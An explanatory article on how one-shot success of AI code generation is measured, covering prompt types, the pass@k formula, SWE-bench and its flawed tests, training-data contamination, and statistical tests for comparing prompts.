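# Simple and elaborate prompts for AI code generation: how one-shot success is measured and what the comparisons show

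## Simple prompts, elaborate prompts and the first attempt

A large language model is a computer program trained on enormous amounts of writing and source code to continue text. People give it a piece of text, called a prompt, to have it answer questions, draft letters or write software. A prompt for a programming task may be one plain sentence, or it may run to a page or more, with a role for the model to play, steps to follow, sample solutions and a list of rules. Writing and revising prompts to get better answers is usually called prompt engineering.

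Researchers compare short and long prompts for code by generating programs from each and running them against tests. The comparison depends largely on one-shot success, meaning that the first result delivered for a request is correct.

### How a request becomes code, and why the code varies

A model writes code in tokens, which are small pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. As Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Pass@k*, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and draws one token from that distribution. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process, without running or checking the program.

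The same prompt can produce different code because the model usually draws each token at random, according to its probability. If at some point in a function the model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 30%, about three requests in ten will get the second token, and every later token depends on which one was drawn. The result may differ only in the name of a variable, or it may use another algorithm. A setting called temperature controls how much the output varies. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token.

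Even at temperature zero, a model can produce different code from the same prompt. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, sent ChatGPT each of 829 programming problems five times and found that temperature zero reduced the variation without removing it. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traces the remaining variation to arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracts the enormous number, it gets 0, but if it subtracts the enormous number from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service, and the batch size affects the order of the additions.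 When two tokens are nearly tied, the tiny difference this makes can change which one the model chooses.

Users cannot set the temperature to zero on many current models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the temperature setting from any request in which the model reasons before it answers. AWS's model card, *Claude Fable 5*, allows only the default temperature of 1.0 for that Anthropic model.

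A prompt has a probability of success, and one answer is weak evidence of that probability. The usual score is pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer passes all the tests.

### One task, four prompts

Take a small task, dividing a restaurant bill. The simplest request is one sentence.

> Write a Python function `split_bill(total, people)` that splits a restaurant bill evenly.

A user who has picked up some tips on prompting might dress the same sentence up.

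> You are a world-class Python engineer with twenty years of experience. Write a Python function `split_bill(total, people)` that splits a restaurant bill evenly. Think step by step before you write the code.

Another user might add examples of what goes in and what should come out.

> Write a Python function `split_bill(total, people)` that splits a restaurant bill evenly.
>
> `split_bill(1000, 4)` returns `[250, 250, 250, 250]`
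>
> `split_bill(1000, 3)` returns `[334, 333, 333]`

And a user who has thought about the awkward cases might write down rules.

> Write a Python function `split_bill(total, people)` that splits a restaurant bill evenly. The total is a whole number of cents. Return a list with one share per person, in whole cents. The shares must add up to the total exactly; if cents are left over, the first people in the list pay one cent more each. Raise a `ValueError` if `people` is less than 1 or `total` is negative. Do not use floating-point numbers, and do not print anything.

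One line of code that divides the total by the number of people is a reasonable answer to the one-sentence prompt. For ten dollars and three people, it returns 3.333..., which is fine if the user wanted a rough figure but a bug if they wanted three amounts that people can pay, and the prompt doesn't specify which.

The prompt with the engineer in it does too, although it is more than twice as long. It adds two kinds of text. The twenty years of experience are a matter of wording, meaning style and tone, as are politeness, urgency and flattery. "Think step by step" is a technique, meaning an instruction on how to proceed. Either addition might make a good program more likely, but neither changes which programs are good.

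Once the rules are in the prompt, a function that returns 3.333 is wrong, and so is one that crashes with an unhelpful message when nobody is at the table. The content of a prompt is its information about what the code must do, and a full statement of that information, with limits, edge cases and forbidden behaviour, is a specification. A fairly easy test of whether a sentence is content is whether deleting it would make some previously wrong program acceptable. Deleting the sentence about the engineer changes nothing, but deleting the one about leftover cents makes several new answers acceptable.

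The two examples are hard to classify, because researchers usually treat examples as a technique, but these also add a good deal of content. They show that amounts are in cents, that the function returns a list, and that the first person pays the odd cent. They also leave some cases open. If three people split a bill of 1001 cents, two cents are left over, and both `[334, 334, 333]` and `[335, 333, 333]` are consistent with the examples. Under the written rule, `[334, 334, 333]` is correct.

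Real prompts mix the three ingredients, so when a long prompt does better than a short one, the total score cannot show whether the improvement came from the persona, the procedure or one sentence about leftover cents.

### What "prompt engineering" covers

The literature mostly doesn't draw these distinctions. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and criticizes its conflicting vocabulary. It breaks a prompt into a directive (the actual request), examples, output format instructions, style instructions, a role, and additional information such as facts needed for the task. Roles and style instructions are wording in the sense above, while the directive and additional information are mostly content. The report treats technique separately, as a blueprint for structuring one prompt or a sequence of several, and catalogues 58 techniques for text. It defines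 prompt engineering as the repeated cycle of running a prompt on a set of cases, scoring the answers and changing the prompt.

Studies of code use the term "prompt engineering" even more broadly. *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate the Need for Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sorts a dozen published approaches by the prompt engineering techniques they use, which include "expert" personas, worked examples, written-out reasoning, domain knowledge and systems of cooperating models. One of the approaches, LDB, runs the generated program block by block and gives the model the values of the program's variables so that it can find the mistake. This information, called execution feedback, is very different from telling a model that it is an expert, because it supplies facts about the program that no one had before the program ran. A finding that "prompt engineering helps"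 or "doesn't help" therefore means little unless the reader knows which technique the researchers tried.

### The two meanings of "one-shot"

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper tested the model under three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the model received only a natural-language instruction. In the one-shot condition it also received one demonstration of the task, and in the few-shot condition as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. A "shot" here is a worked example in the prompt, and the terms don't refer to how many tries the model gets.

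Outside that literature, people use "one shot" to mean one try. OpenAI's *Frontend with GPT-5* praises the model for building complete web applications "in one shot", meaning from a single request. The two senses are independent, so a zero-shot prompt can succeed in one shot. Some writers blur them. Gadesha's IBM explainer *What is one shot prompting?* defines the method as giving a model "a single example or prompt", which covers both.

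Even where "one-shot" clearly refers to attempts, it does not always mean a single attempt. *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of difficult optimisation problems, ran a "one-shot" experiment in which each model could submit up to five programs per problem, with feedback after each failure. It allowed the extra submissions because a first answer might contain a plan but no code, or exceed a time limit for a trivial reason.

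The term "zero-shot" can also mislead, because it suggests a short prompt. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for a specialised business programming language, uses a zero-shot prompt that opens with an expert persona, gives the specification and a list of constraints, and ends with instructions on the output format. It counts as zero-shot only because the researchers removed a syntax example that their software normally includes. The two-shot prompt adds two example specifications, each with its finished program, from a pool separate from the test tasks.

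Those two demonstrations show how *other* tasks were solved, so they convey the syntax and the expected form of an answer, whereas the restaurant examples above, with values such as `(1000, 3)` and `[334, 333, 333]`, describe the function the user wants. Both are called "examples", but a result about one may not apply to the other.

### Chain-of-thought prompts and reasoning models

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The rationale is that a model generates each token from the tokens before it, so a written plan ("the remainder is one cent, give it to the first person") becomes part of the input for the code.

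There are several ways to ask a model for step-by-step reasoning. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) describes the original form, in which the prompt contains worked examples that spell out the reasoning between question and answer. A zero-shot version drops the examples and keeps only an instruction such as "think step by step". In the version that Wang and colleagues used for code, the model first writes its reasoning about the problem, and the researchers then add that reasoning to the task description in another request.

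Other techniques also need several requests. In Recursive Criticism and Improvement, the model looks for faults in its own answer and then rewrites it. In self-planning, it drafts a numbered plan before it writes the code. When software carries out these steps automatically, the user sees one result, which can still be a one-shot success.

Reasoning models produce such intermediate steps without being asked, because their developers trained them to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early example. Users can adjust how much these models reason with an effort setting, which runs from low to max in GPT-6.1 Sol. Several of the strongest current models don't let users turn reasoning off. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, thinking is always on in Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, though Opus 5.5 may answer an easy question directly. Adding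 "think step by step" to a prompt for such a model asks for something it would usually do anyway.

### Coding agents

A model on its own returns text and stops. In a coding agent, software gives the model tools and runs it in a loop, so it can read files, run commands, edit code and use the results until it judges the task complete or its budget runs out. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of engineering simulations, includes both setups. In its single-pass setting, the model responds once and cannot run anything. Its agents can run their code, read the errors and revise, for up to 200 rounds in some configurations.

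An agent may thus write a dozen broken versions before anyone sees a result, but one-shot success depends on the first version it hands over. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), a study of AI-written programs that have to cooperate with others, compares code from a single prompt and a single generation, the first program an agent submits for evaluation, and the program the same agent submits after using feedback from evaluations to improve its work. A correct single generation and a correct first submission are both one-shot successes, but a program repaired using the evaluator's results is not.

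In some experiments, the line between a first attempt and a revised one is less clear. The agents in *AgentScript-Eval* could run their programs against the task's own checks while they worked, so the first file they delivered had in effect already been graded.

Agents also make it harder to say what counts as a simple prompt. A user may type nine words, but the model receives those plus a system prompt, which is text that the agent's makers place before every request, and often an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, in which a project's programmers have written down their conventions. The full prompt is therefore long, and other people wrote most of it.

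### Why anyone asks whether elaborate prompts still help

Elaborate prompting was developed for models that needed it. Tony and colleagues searched the literature in October 2023 and found 15 techniques that might suit code, from 13 papers published between 2020 and 2023. Researchers had tested these techniques on the models of the day, including GPT-3, Codex, PaLM and GPT-3.5. Most of the techniques were designed for arithmetic, common-sense questions and logic puzzles, and only two of the 13 papers tested one on code.

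Wang and colleagues describe a similar history in software engineering. Earlier models often did badly with a plain instruction, so researchers added examples, reasoning steps, personas and rounds of correction. They developed many of these techniques on ChatGPT-3.5, the only option at the time. By late 2024 there were much stronger models, including reasoning models that work step by step without being prompted to. Wang and colleagues therefore ask what the techniques do for models that no longer have the weaknesses they made up for.

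Model makers have since raised the same doubt about their own products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that older prompts tend to over-specify the process, because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it deleted most of the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, for its newest models. The doubt applies mostly to technique, which a better model may be able to supply for itself. It does not extend to content, because training cannot reveal which of three diners a particular user wants to charge the extra cent.

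## Measuring whether the first answer works

To judge whether a program is correct, someone must first decide what it should do. Researchers usually record these decisions as tests, each of which runs the program on a particular input and compares the result with the expected one. For a program that splits a restaurant bill, a test might check that `split_bill(1000, 3)` returns `[334, 333, 333]`, so that the first person pays the extra cent. Most experiments count a program as correct only if it passes every test.

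Researchers normally hide the tests from the model, because a model that saw them could write a program that only returns the expected results for those tests. The prompt must therefore give a good programmer enough information to work out what the tests will check. For example, if a prompt for a bill-splitting program doesn't say who pays the leftover cent, a test of that rule only measures whether the model guessed correctly.

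### HumanEval

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern for this kind of experiment. Until then, researchers had often scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, using measures such as BLEU, which counts the runs of words that two texts share. But a program can be correct without resembling the reference, or fail because of a single character. When Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU scores for the output of Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, programs that failed the tests often scored higher than programs that passed.

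The Codex researchers measured success by running the generated code. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 Python problems. Each gives the model a function's name and arguments and a short description of what the function should do, often with an example or two. The model writes the rest, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem check it. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already held solutions to many existing exercises. With one sample per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems and GPT-3 solved none.

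One of the problems is to count the vowels in a word, where "y" counts only at the end. All eight sample answers printed in the paper are wrong. Four count every "y", three never count it, and one returns zero for every word. The problem description stated the rule, but the 2021 model still didn't follow it.

### The pass@k formula

One sample per problem gives a rough score, because a model's answers vary from one request to the next. Researchers therefore draw many samples and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes all the tests.

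One way to measure pass@5 is to draw five samples for each problem and check whether any of them works, but the result for each problem then depends on a single draw of five. Chen and colleagues instead drew 200 samples per problem and used all of them. If n is the number of samples and c the number of correct ones, they calculate the share of all possible groups of k samples, taken from these n, that contain at least one correct program.

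It is easier to count the groups that contain none. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n, k) possible groups, and since n − c of the samples are wrong, C(n − c, k) of those groups consist entirely of wrong programs. All the others contain a correct one, so

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the score for the benchmark is the average of this number over all problems.

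Suppose a model produces 10 programs for a problem and 3 of them are correct. The formula gives a pass@1 of 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share of programs that are correct. There are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five programs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Pass@8 is 1 because only seven programs are wrong, so any group of eight includes a correct one.

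The formula with combinations gives an unbiased estimate because any five of the ten samples are five independent draws from the model. The chance that they include a correct program is the quantity the researchers want, and averaging over every possible group of five doesn't change the expected value. Chen and colleagues show that treating 0.30 as the model's true success rate and calculating 1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵, which gives 0.83, is biased. The measured rate is only an estimate, and its errors don't cancel out in this calculation. If the true rate is 0.3 and one experiment measures 0.2 while another measures 0.4, the results are 0.67 and 0.92, which average about 0.80 and are therefore too low on average.

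The formula is still the standard one. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a study of a system in which several models write code together, uses it unchanged.

Pass@1 is the relevant measure of one-shot success because a larger k assumes access to tests that most users don't have. As Chen and colleagues point out, pass@k is the score of the best of k samples as picked by someone who already knows the tests. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample, and 77.5% when the tests could be used to pick the best of 100. When the researchers instead picked the sample whose tokens had the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%, so most of the gain from 100 samples was available only to someone who could already check the answer.

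The best settings also depend on k. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps when only one of a hundred answers has to be right. A prompt that makes a model's answers more varied could likewise raise pass@100 and lower pass@1.

### What an average hides

Pass@1 is an average over tasks, so models that behave very differently can have the same score. For example, if Model A always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, while Model B solves each task in half of its attempts, both have a pass@1 of 0.5.

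| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pass@3 (at least one of three tries succeeds) | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| All three tries succeed | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Model B fails three times in a row with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so its pass@3 is 0.875. The probability that it succeeds three times in a row is also 0.125. Asking again usually works with Model B if the user can tell a good answer from a bad one, but it doesn't help with Model A.

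Real models differ in this way too. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* lists scores on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 52.9% of single tries and GPT-5.2 on 51.7%, a gap small enough to be chance. Over five tries, Opus 4.6 solved 70.8% of the tasks at least once and GPT-5.2 solved 58.3%. If both sets of scores come from the same five runs, GPT-5.2 succeeded on about 89% of its tries at the tasks it solved at least once, and Opus 4.6 on about 75%.

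Some benchmarks now publish how much results vary along with the average. For Senior SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks for agents, the data company Snorkel AI (2026) reports pass@1, pass@3 and "pass^3", the share of tasks that an agent solves on all three trials.

When comparing prompts, how successes are spread across tasks matters more than the average success rate. A better prompt can't raise the success rate on a task the model always solves, and it will probably help on a task the model never solves only if it adds something the model lacked. It is most likely to help on borderline tasks, which the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. All the tasks are borderline for Model B, and none are for Model A.

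### Resolution rate on real repositories

HumanEval problems need only a few lines of code each and depend on nothing outside the function, but most professional programming changes a large body of existing code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from the history of 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each project keeps its code in a repository, a folder that also records every past change. Users report bugs and request features in "issues", and programmers propose changes in "pull requests" (PRs), which maintainers review before merging them into the main code.

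SWE-bench started from about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. It then ran the new tests on the code before and after each change, and kept as tasks the 2,294 pull requests for which at least one test failed before the change and passed after it.

For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch, a list of edits to the code. The researchers apply the patch and run two groups of tests. One checks that the issue is fixed, and the other, with a median of 51 tests, checks that nothing else has broken. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes, so a patch that fails even one test scores the same as no patch. The resolution rate is the share of tasks the model resolves.

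The average issue is 195 words long, the average repository has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix edits 33 lines, so much of the difficulty is finding where to edit. The best model in the original experiment, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It had no tools. A search program added files that shared words with the issue to the prompt. At one typical prompt length, the program found none of the files that needed editing in almost half the tasks.

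Some of the tasks were also unfair, with vague descriptions or tests that rejected good fixes. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. For the next year and a half, it was the standard benchmark for AI companies to quote when they launched a model.

### One attempt for the user, many for the model

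Since then, coding agents have replaced single answers on this kind of task, and "one attempt" has become harder to define. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, ran seven leading models as agents on 100 difficult repository tasks. Depending on the model, the median run took between 33 and 166 steps, such as opening a file or running a command, and the number of steps had little relation to the score. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, one customer describes the model opening the web pages it had built at desktop and phone widths, noticing that a checkout button was off the screen, and fixing it before handing the work back, so the user saw one attempt although the model had made at least two.

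For an agent, deciding whether a draft is ready to deliver is a little like choosing one of 100 Codex samples without the tests. The agent has better evidence than the researchers who made that choice, because it can run the repository's existing tests and write new ones, but the hidden tests are run only after it has finished.

The tests an agent writes also reflect its own misunderstandings. If an agent writing a bill-splitting program assumes that the last diner pays the odd cent, it will probably write a test that expects this, and the program will pass. Execution feedback is good at catching code that doesn't do what the agent intended, but it can't reveal that the user intended something else unless the repository contains that information.

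How much checking an agent can do depends on the software around the model and on its budget, and both affect the score. In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave its agents better software and changed their token limits. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, performance improved significantly when it re-ran key models. Two prompts are therefore comparable only if everything else stays the same. A score based on several attempts can still measure first answers. Anthropic's score for Opus 5 on the Frontier-Bench benchmark, for example, is the mean of five separate first deliveries per task, not the best of five.

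### Tests that accept wrong code

A test suite can only catch the mistakes its writers thought of. If the only test for the restaurant bill were `split_bill(1000, 4)`, a program that divides 1000 by 4 and repeats the answer four times would pass, even though it would be wrong for three people.

HumanEval's original tests let some wrong code pass. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a method for generating extra tests, and used it to give HumanEval 80 times as many. Scores fell for almost every model, with pass@1 dropping by up to 19.3%. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions were also wrong, and the researchers corrected them.

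Tests from real projects also turned out to be weak. Programmers write them to check one particular fix, not to tell every good fix from every bad one. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests for parts of the affected code that the original tests never ran. Then another model wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and the researchers added tests to catch them.

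The 30 best agents had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth.

A task from Django, a framework for building websites, shows the kind of mistake. The issue asked for a different way of passing a database password to another program, through a channel that accepts only text. The original test used a text password. Twenty-five patches passed it without converting the password to text first, so they would fail on a password stored as a number. This example is debatable, since the issue as Yu and colleagues summarise it doesn't mention numeric passwords. They also relied on a majority vote among three language models to judge which patches were wrong. Their procedure includes steps to remove tests that reject valid alternatives, but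 some of the 2,184 patches may still be defensible.

### Tests that reject correct code

The opposite mistake matters even more for research on prompts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the reasoning model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, although all 138 had passed the 2024 review.

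In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One issue is a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of programs, to use Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One pull request in SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

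Adding "call the function `get_annotation`" to the prompt would turn the pyreverse failure into a success without making the program any better. In an experiment, this would look like a gain from more detailed prompting. The added detail would give the model information it needed, but only because the tests expect that particular name.

How often tests reject valid patches depends on which tasks are examined. In a study by the research organisation METR, described below, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, where flawed tests are probably more common.

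### Training on the test problems

SWE-bench tasks come from public repositories, which companies also use to train models. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one Django task given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning referred to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1.

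HumanEval has been public since 2021. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites research from 2024 that tested models on problems from HumanEval and a similar benchmark called MBPP. Models did better on problems that closely resembled their training data than on problems that didn't, with a performance gap of between 32% and 62.5%. Part of that gap may be because common problems are also easier.

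Anthropic's screening flagged some SWE-bench problems for signs of memorization, according to its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, which *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes. The company says the model's lead over its predecessor holds without those problems, but the published scores include them.

If a model has seen a benchmark's fixes in training, short prompts probably look better in experiments than they are, because the model needs only enough description to recognise the task. A user's own project is usually not in the training data, so the model can't fill in missing details from memory.

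### Passing the tests and passing review

Code can pass every test, even good ones, and still be poor. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists qualities that test-based scoring leaves out, including security, readability, efficiency, consistent style and ease of maintenance.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the gap between passing SWE-bench and being accepted by a project's maintainers. METR had four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches by AI agents, without telling them who or what had written each one. The patches came from five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes, and gave their main reason.

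Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which had been merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. After the adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test score, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Maintainers rejected patches for poor style, ignoring the project's conventions, breaking other code, or not fixing the problem.

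The study covers one benchmark and models that have since been replaced. The agents also couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, as human programmers normally can. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, and thinks it likely that better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems. If that is right, tests alone can miss an advantage of a longer prompt. For example, describing a project's conventions might make a maintainer considerably more likely to accept the patch without raising the resolution rate.

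Measuring acceptance can even reverse a ranking of models. Senior SWE-Bench has a "basic" solve rate and a "tasteful" one, which also takes account of design preferences. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 leads Claude Fable 5 on the basic rate, 56.8% to 46.5%, but trails it on the tasteful rate, 15.9% to 29.1%.

### Other ways to score an answer

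Pass-or-fail scoring also doesn't measure how far a failed solution was from correct. It gives zero both to a `split_bill` that fails only when nobody is at the table and to one that returns fractions of a cent, prints messages and crashes on a negative total.

Counting defects per task would separate them. But the count depends on how finely someone divides up the requirements, and one defect that deletes a customer's data matters more than ten misspelled messages. Pigott's benchmark comes close to solving this. Each task has a list of weighted criteria, so an agent can earn partial credit, and some criteria are "blockers", meaning a maintainer would reject the whole change if it failed them. Before using a task, Pigott checked that the reference solution scored 1 and the untouched repository scored 0.

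Another option is to count the corrections a user sends before accepting the code. One-shot success means a count of zero. This measure is close to what users care about because it distinguishes answers that need one correction from answers that need many. However, it requires real users or a convincing simulation of them, and a patient user will ask for more changes than a hurried one. A low count can also mean that the user gave up.

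METR measures human acceptance, which covers everything a reviewer notices, including things nobody thought to test. This measure is expensive and noisy. METR's maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. They rated the human fixes about 90% ready on average but would have merged only 68% of them, and much of the disagreement was about whether nearly finished patches were good enough to merge.

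### Where HumanEval and SWE-bench stand in late 2026

Comparisons between leading models now largely omit HumanEval. Anthropic published no HumanEval score with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, as WaveSpeedAI's *Claude Fable 5 Just Shipped* notes. In November, the main results table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), the launch post for a coding model, listed five newer benchmarks but not HumanEval or SWE-bench.

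Small benchmarks of this kind become less useful for comparison as scores approach 100%. On SvelteBench, which tests code for a web framework called Svelte, 31 models had an average pass@1 of 100% in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.3%, below several older Claude models, so the ranking near the top is a poor measure of ability. If a one-line prompt already scores 100%, the benchmark can't show whether an elaborate prompt is better.

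Scores on SWE-bench Verified are also near the ceiling. A table in R&D World (2026) gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 95.0%, up from Claude 2's 1.96% on the original benchmark. Models have improved enormously, but a score that high is odd. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found 59.4% of them, or 82, flawed. A model that scores 95% fails only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the flawed ones, which OpenAI described as extremely difficult or impossible to solve. It may have passed some by guessing a project's habits and others because it had seen the fix in training.

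OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

Newer benchmarks leave more room for improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score in Cognition's table for FrontierCode 2.0, at 47.3%. It also leads Pigott's benchmark with 67.3%. On 80 of the 100 tasks in Pigott's benchmark, no model earned full credit in all five runs.

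## Telling a real difference between two prompts from chance

Suppose a one-line prompt solves 144 of HumanEval's 164 problems (87.8%) and a long, structured prompt solves 148 (90.2%). Chance alone could easily produce a gap of four problems, so it isn't good evidence that the extra text helped. The long prompt might solve 145 or 151 on another run.

### The margin of error of one score

On 164 tasks, each task is worth 0.6 percentage points. Researchers usually express the uncertainty of a score as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that in 95% of repeated experiments it would contain the true value. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks of a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks, so the true value is the success rate on the whole pool. For a score p on n tasks, the interval is

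p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 164, the standard error is 0.023 and the 95% confidence interval is ±4.6 points, or roughly 85% to 95%. At a score of 50%, the interval widens to almost ±8 points.

Results from very small sets of tasks can be misleading. İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, tested a long prompt that told the model to try to prove its own code wrong, as the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientists should do with their theories. In a pilot with seven problems, the long prompt solved one more problem than the plain one, a gain of 14 percentage points. On 163 problems, it again solved one more, a gain of 0.6 points.

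### Comparing prompts on the same tasks

The gap between two scores is more uncertain than either score, because both can be off. Running both prompts on the same tasks removes some of that uncertainty, since neither prompt can get an easier set. It also lets researchers count the tasks that only one prompt solved, rather than just compare total scores.

In both of the following cases, the short prompt solves 90 of 164 tasks and the long prompt solves 100.

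| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both prompts solve the task | 88 | 70 |
| Only the long prompt solves it | 12 | 30 |
| Only the short prompt solves it | 2 | 20 |
| Neither solves it | 62 | 44 |
| Gain from the long prompt | 6.1 points | 6.1 points |
| 95% interval for the gain | +1.7 to +10.5 | −2.3 to +14.5 |
| Exact p-value | 0.013 | 0.20 |

The p-value comes from McNemar's test, which ignores tasks where both prompts succeeded or both failed. If the prompts were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of being the one that succeeded on any remaining task. The p-value is the probability that these chances would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

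In a small example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), two methods try 20 tasks and agree on 11. Of the other nine, the new method wins eight and loses one. If the methods were equally good, each of those nine results would be a coin flip. Nine flips have 2⁹ = 512 possible outcomes, of which one has no losses and nine have exactly one, so the chance of at most one loss is 10/512, or about 0.02. Doubling it to include equally lopsided results in the old method's favor gives p = 0.04.

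The same calculation explains the table. Flipping a fair coin for each task would rarely split 14 tasks 12 to 2, but it would often split 50 tasks 30 to 20. A paper that reports only "54.9% against 61.0%" omits this split, so readers can't tell the two cases apart.

Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05, but that cutoff is arbitrary. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers seven pairs of models whose scores differed by at most 2 points. Six pairs showed no significant difference on any of four tests. For the seventh, an approximate version of McNemar's test gave p = 0.049 and the exact version gave p = 0.054.

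### The same prompt, run twice

Because answers vary even at temperature zero, some of the tasks that only one of two prompts solved would have had a different result if the same prompt had been run again. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web programming benchmark, happens to measure this variation. One experiment compared a model working alone with the same model helped by a simulated user, who stepped in only after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should therefore have been identical, and the temperature was zero, but on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) the first attempt passed in one condition and failed in the other.

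If HumanEval's problems flipped between passing and failing at that rate, about 19 of the 164 would change between two runs of the same prompt. If each of those 19 were equally likely to change in either direction, the two totals would typically differ by around four tasks, and in one comparison out of twenty they would differ by about nine or more, which is over 5 percentage points. Short functions probably flip less often than web projects, but the example shows how easily one run of a prompt can outscore another by chance.

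Agents add to the variation because they take many steps, and each step depends on the earlier ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 task attempts on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models, two agent programs and two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores more stable.

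One pair of their runs shows how a small difference grows. The task was to add a feature to Django's Paginator class, and at temperature zero both runs began with the same 93 tokens. Then the model wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

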